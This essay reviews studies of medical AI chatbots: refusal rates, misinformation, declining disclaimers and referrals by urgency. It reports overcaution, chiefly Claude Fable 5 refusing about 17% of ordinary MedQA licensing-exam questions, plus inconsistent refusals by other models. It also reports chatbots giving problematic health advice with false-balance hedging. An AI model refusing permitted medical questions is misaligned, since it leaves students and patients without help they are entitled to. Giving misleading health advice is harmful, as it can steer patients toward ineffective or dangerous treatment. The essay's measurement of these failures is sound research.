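The clearest recent case of wrongful refusal involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused 222 of the 1,273 MedQA questions (17.4%), while two older Claude models and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4%. Fable 5 scored 79.7%, the lowest of the four models, when refusals counted as wrong answers, and 96.6%, the highest, when they were excluded.

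Difficulty doesn't explain these refusals, since all three other models correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions. Many refusals on another exam benchmark contained no text, which suggests a filter rather than doubt about the answer. Anthropic describes a safeguard against misuse of biology and chemistry, but Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether it caused the refusals. About 92% of the refused MedQA questions came from the basic-science part of the licensing exam. The published shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions and 3% of the more clinical ones, so a medical student would have noticed the problem more than a patient would.

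Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question once, through Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model answers blocked requests, but this never happened in the study. People who used Fable 5 in a product where the older model did take over would have seen fewer refusals. The study also didn't include the later versions, 5.1 and 5.2.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions are otherwise rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports rates from zero to 0.44% for four models across nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate, and its refusals were mostly in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%), with none in English, so a low average can hide worse service for some groups of users. Refusals can also be inconsistent. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Gemini sometimes answered a question about a cancer drug and then refused the same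 question on another attempt.

A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without fulfilling more harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions for a health-care robot and on matching harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average. The rate at which models refused harmless instructions had almost no correlation with the rate at which they fulfilled harmful ones (−0.10), so the models must differ in how well they tell harmful from harmless instructions, and not just in how readily they refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions but only 0.2% of MedQA questions, so a model's rate of wrongful refusal in one task is a poor guide to its rate in another.

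### Five chatbots that almost never refused

Five consumer chatbots often gave poor advice in a test where they rarely refused or added warnings. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 50 prompts about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers, judging 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

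The chatbots refused only 2 of the 250 prompts and gave few caveats. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended prompts, which usually asked for a list. (BMJ Group also reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That doesn't fit the statistics in the paper's abstract, and 29 is probably the number of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree.)

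These figures don't show how often chatbots mislead ordinary users today, because the researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation and ran the test in February 2025. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, the chatbots included ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022.

More cautious wording would not necessarily have improved the answers. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* quotes the study's criticism of hedging that gave "false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims. A chatbot that says experts disagree about whether a useless stem cell treatment works sounds careful but misleads the patient.

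### Fewer disclaimers but plenty of referrals

Disclaimers used to be more common. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 a set of 500 commonly searched health questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your physician" did not count. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

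The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each later year has a different mix of companies. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

For images such as X-rays and mammograms, Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

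Even the old disclaimers weren't well matched to the risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of answers about mental health, but in 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% about drug safety and interactions, so the woman on lithium would almost certainly not have seen one.

Referrals are a different matter. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, took 227 questions that real patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 answered all of them in July 2025, which gave 908 responses. The researchers scored each response by the strongest advice it contained:

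1. No disclaimer or referral
2. A general disclaimer
3. Advice to see a professional if symptoms persist or get worse
4. Advice to see a professional
5. Advice to see a professional urgently

About 97% of the responses recommended a professional in some form, and fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. For all four models, the advice became stronger as urgency rose (p < .001). Of the 160 responses to high-urgency questions, only four fell below level 4.

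Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers by Sharma and colleagues' definition but nearly always told the patients in Reis and colleagues' study to see a doctor. The questions differed, but most of the contrast probably comes from what each group counted. By 2025, models had largely stopped describing their own limits but still referred people to doctors.

Differences in definition may also explain why other studies still find many disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, but the researchers' examples of disclaimers include a reminder that the child's medical team must review the image. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, but in only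 28% of answers to questions with images. The 28% figure is rough because there were only five image questions.

### Which signals follow urgency

A referral helps a patient decide what to do only if it appears more often when the patient needs care. Reis and colleagues published counts that allow an approximate check of this. The last column of the table shows the rate for intermediate and high urgency divided by the rate for low urgency.

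| Advice in the response | Low urgency | Intermediate or high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a professional, urgently or not | at least 57% | at most 99% | at most 1.7 |
| See a professional urgently | 5% | 33% | 6.8 |

More than half of the patients who could have looked after themselves or waited received plain advice to see a doctor, so they could learn little from it about how serious their symptoms were. Advice to see a doctor urgently was much more informative.

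But the models often did not convey urgency. GPT-4o gave urgent advice in only 23 of its 227 responses, two of them to low-urgency questions, so at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency patients received it. Claude Sonnet 4 gave urgent advice 87 times, including to at least 38 of the 110 intermediate patients, who needed an appointment but not immediate care. As with triage errors generally, the difference may reflect Claude's lower threshold for giving urgent advice rather than better judgement.

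GPT-4o scored the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors was only moderate for some models. The doctors chose level 3 more often than GPT-4o did, so the true share of unconditional referrals may be lower than reported. Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was right or where in the answer the referral appeared. The referral's position could matter for Grok 3, whose answers averaged 785 words.

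### Two readings of the missing disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues think the decline in disclaimers is dangerous because models sound authoritative, even accurate ones can be wrong, and people may mistake an answer without a disclaimer for advice that a clinician has approved. Among the image models, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so people may see fewer warnings as they gain more reason to trust the answers. But newer models tend to be more accurate and also to give fewer disclaimers, so accuracy may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded to suit the seriousness of the case.

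A disclaimer attached to every answer doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If every answer has a disclaimer, one with a disclaimer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the disclaimer instead appeared on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, an answer that had it would be wrong about 47% of the time (0.08/0.17), and the user would have good reason to check. Until disclaimers are selective in this way, a chatbot can still help patients by giving a specific referral that says what kind of care to seek, why and by when.

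The second argument is correct about single answers, but someone who believes that chatbots are never wrong would still learn something from a constant disclaimer, at least the first time. The disclaimer might also prompt people to call a doctor even if it taught them nothing.

The evidence on how people react to disclaimers is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Bickmore and colleagues in which people who heard a disclaimer from a voice assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional, which supports Sharma and colleagues. Reis and colleagues also cite work by Henestrosa and Kimmerle that suggests disclaimers alone may hardly change what people think or do. In the warning experiment described earlier, the warning lowered trust but did not significantly change people's confidence about when to rely on AI. A disclaimer also has to be visible to have any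 effect, and Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google does not display its own prominently enough.

The case for specific referrals rests mostly on the problems that occur without them. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* found safety concerns in 56 of 160 chatbot answers about straightening teeth. In 38 of the 56, the chatbot failed to refer a patient who needed an examination or further assessment. This was more common than overconfident wording, which at least one rater noted in 24. Gemini gave 19 of those 24 answers, so its answers would probably have benefited from expressing more doubt as well. The study doesn't show that patients would have followed a better referral.

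### An experiment that could decide between them

A randomised trial could test both readings at once. Participants would work through realistic cases with the same model for several weeks. The researchers would plant errors in some replies, which would be unethical if the participants were ill and seeking advice for themselves. Half the participants would see a disclaimer on every answer, and half would see none. Independently, half would get a plain "see a doctor" when a referral was due, and half would get a specific referral. The main outcome would be whether participants chose the right course of action, reported separately for correct and incorrect replies.

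If Sharma and colleagues are right, the disclaimer should make people less likely to follow the planted errors, and the effect should last. If constant disclaimers are uninformative, the effect should fade within a few weeks, or people should become equally wary of good and bad advice. The specific referral should improve people's choices whether or not they see a disclaimer. Another group could see the disclaimer only on answers the model was unsure of, to test whether selective warnings work better.

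In the Oxford trial, about 44% of chatbot users chose the right course of action. A trial that scored one choice per person would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50% from changing either the disclaimer or the referral, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both would not require more people, because each participant counts in both comparisons. Testing the selective disclaimer as well would require about 1,500 more.
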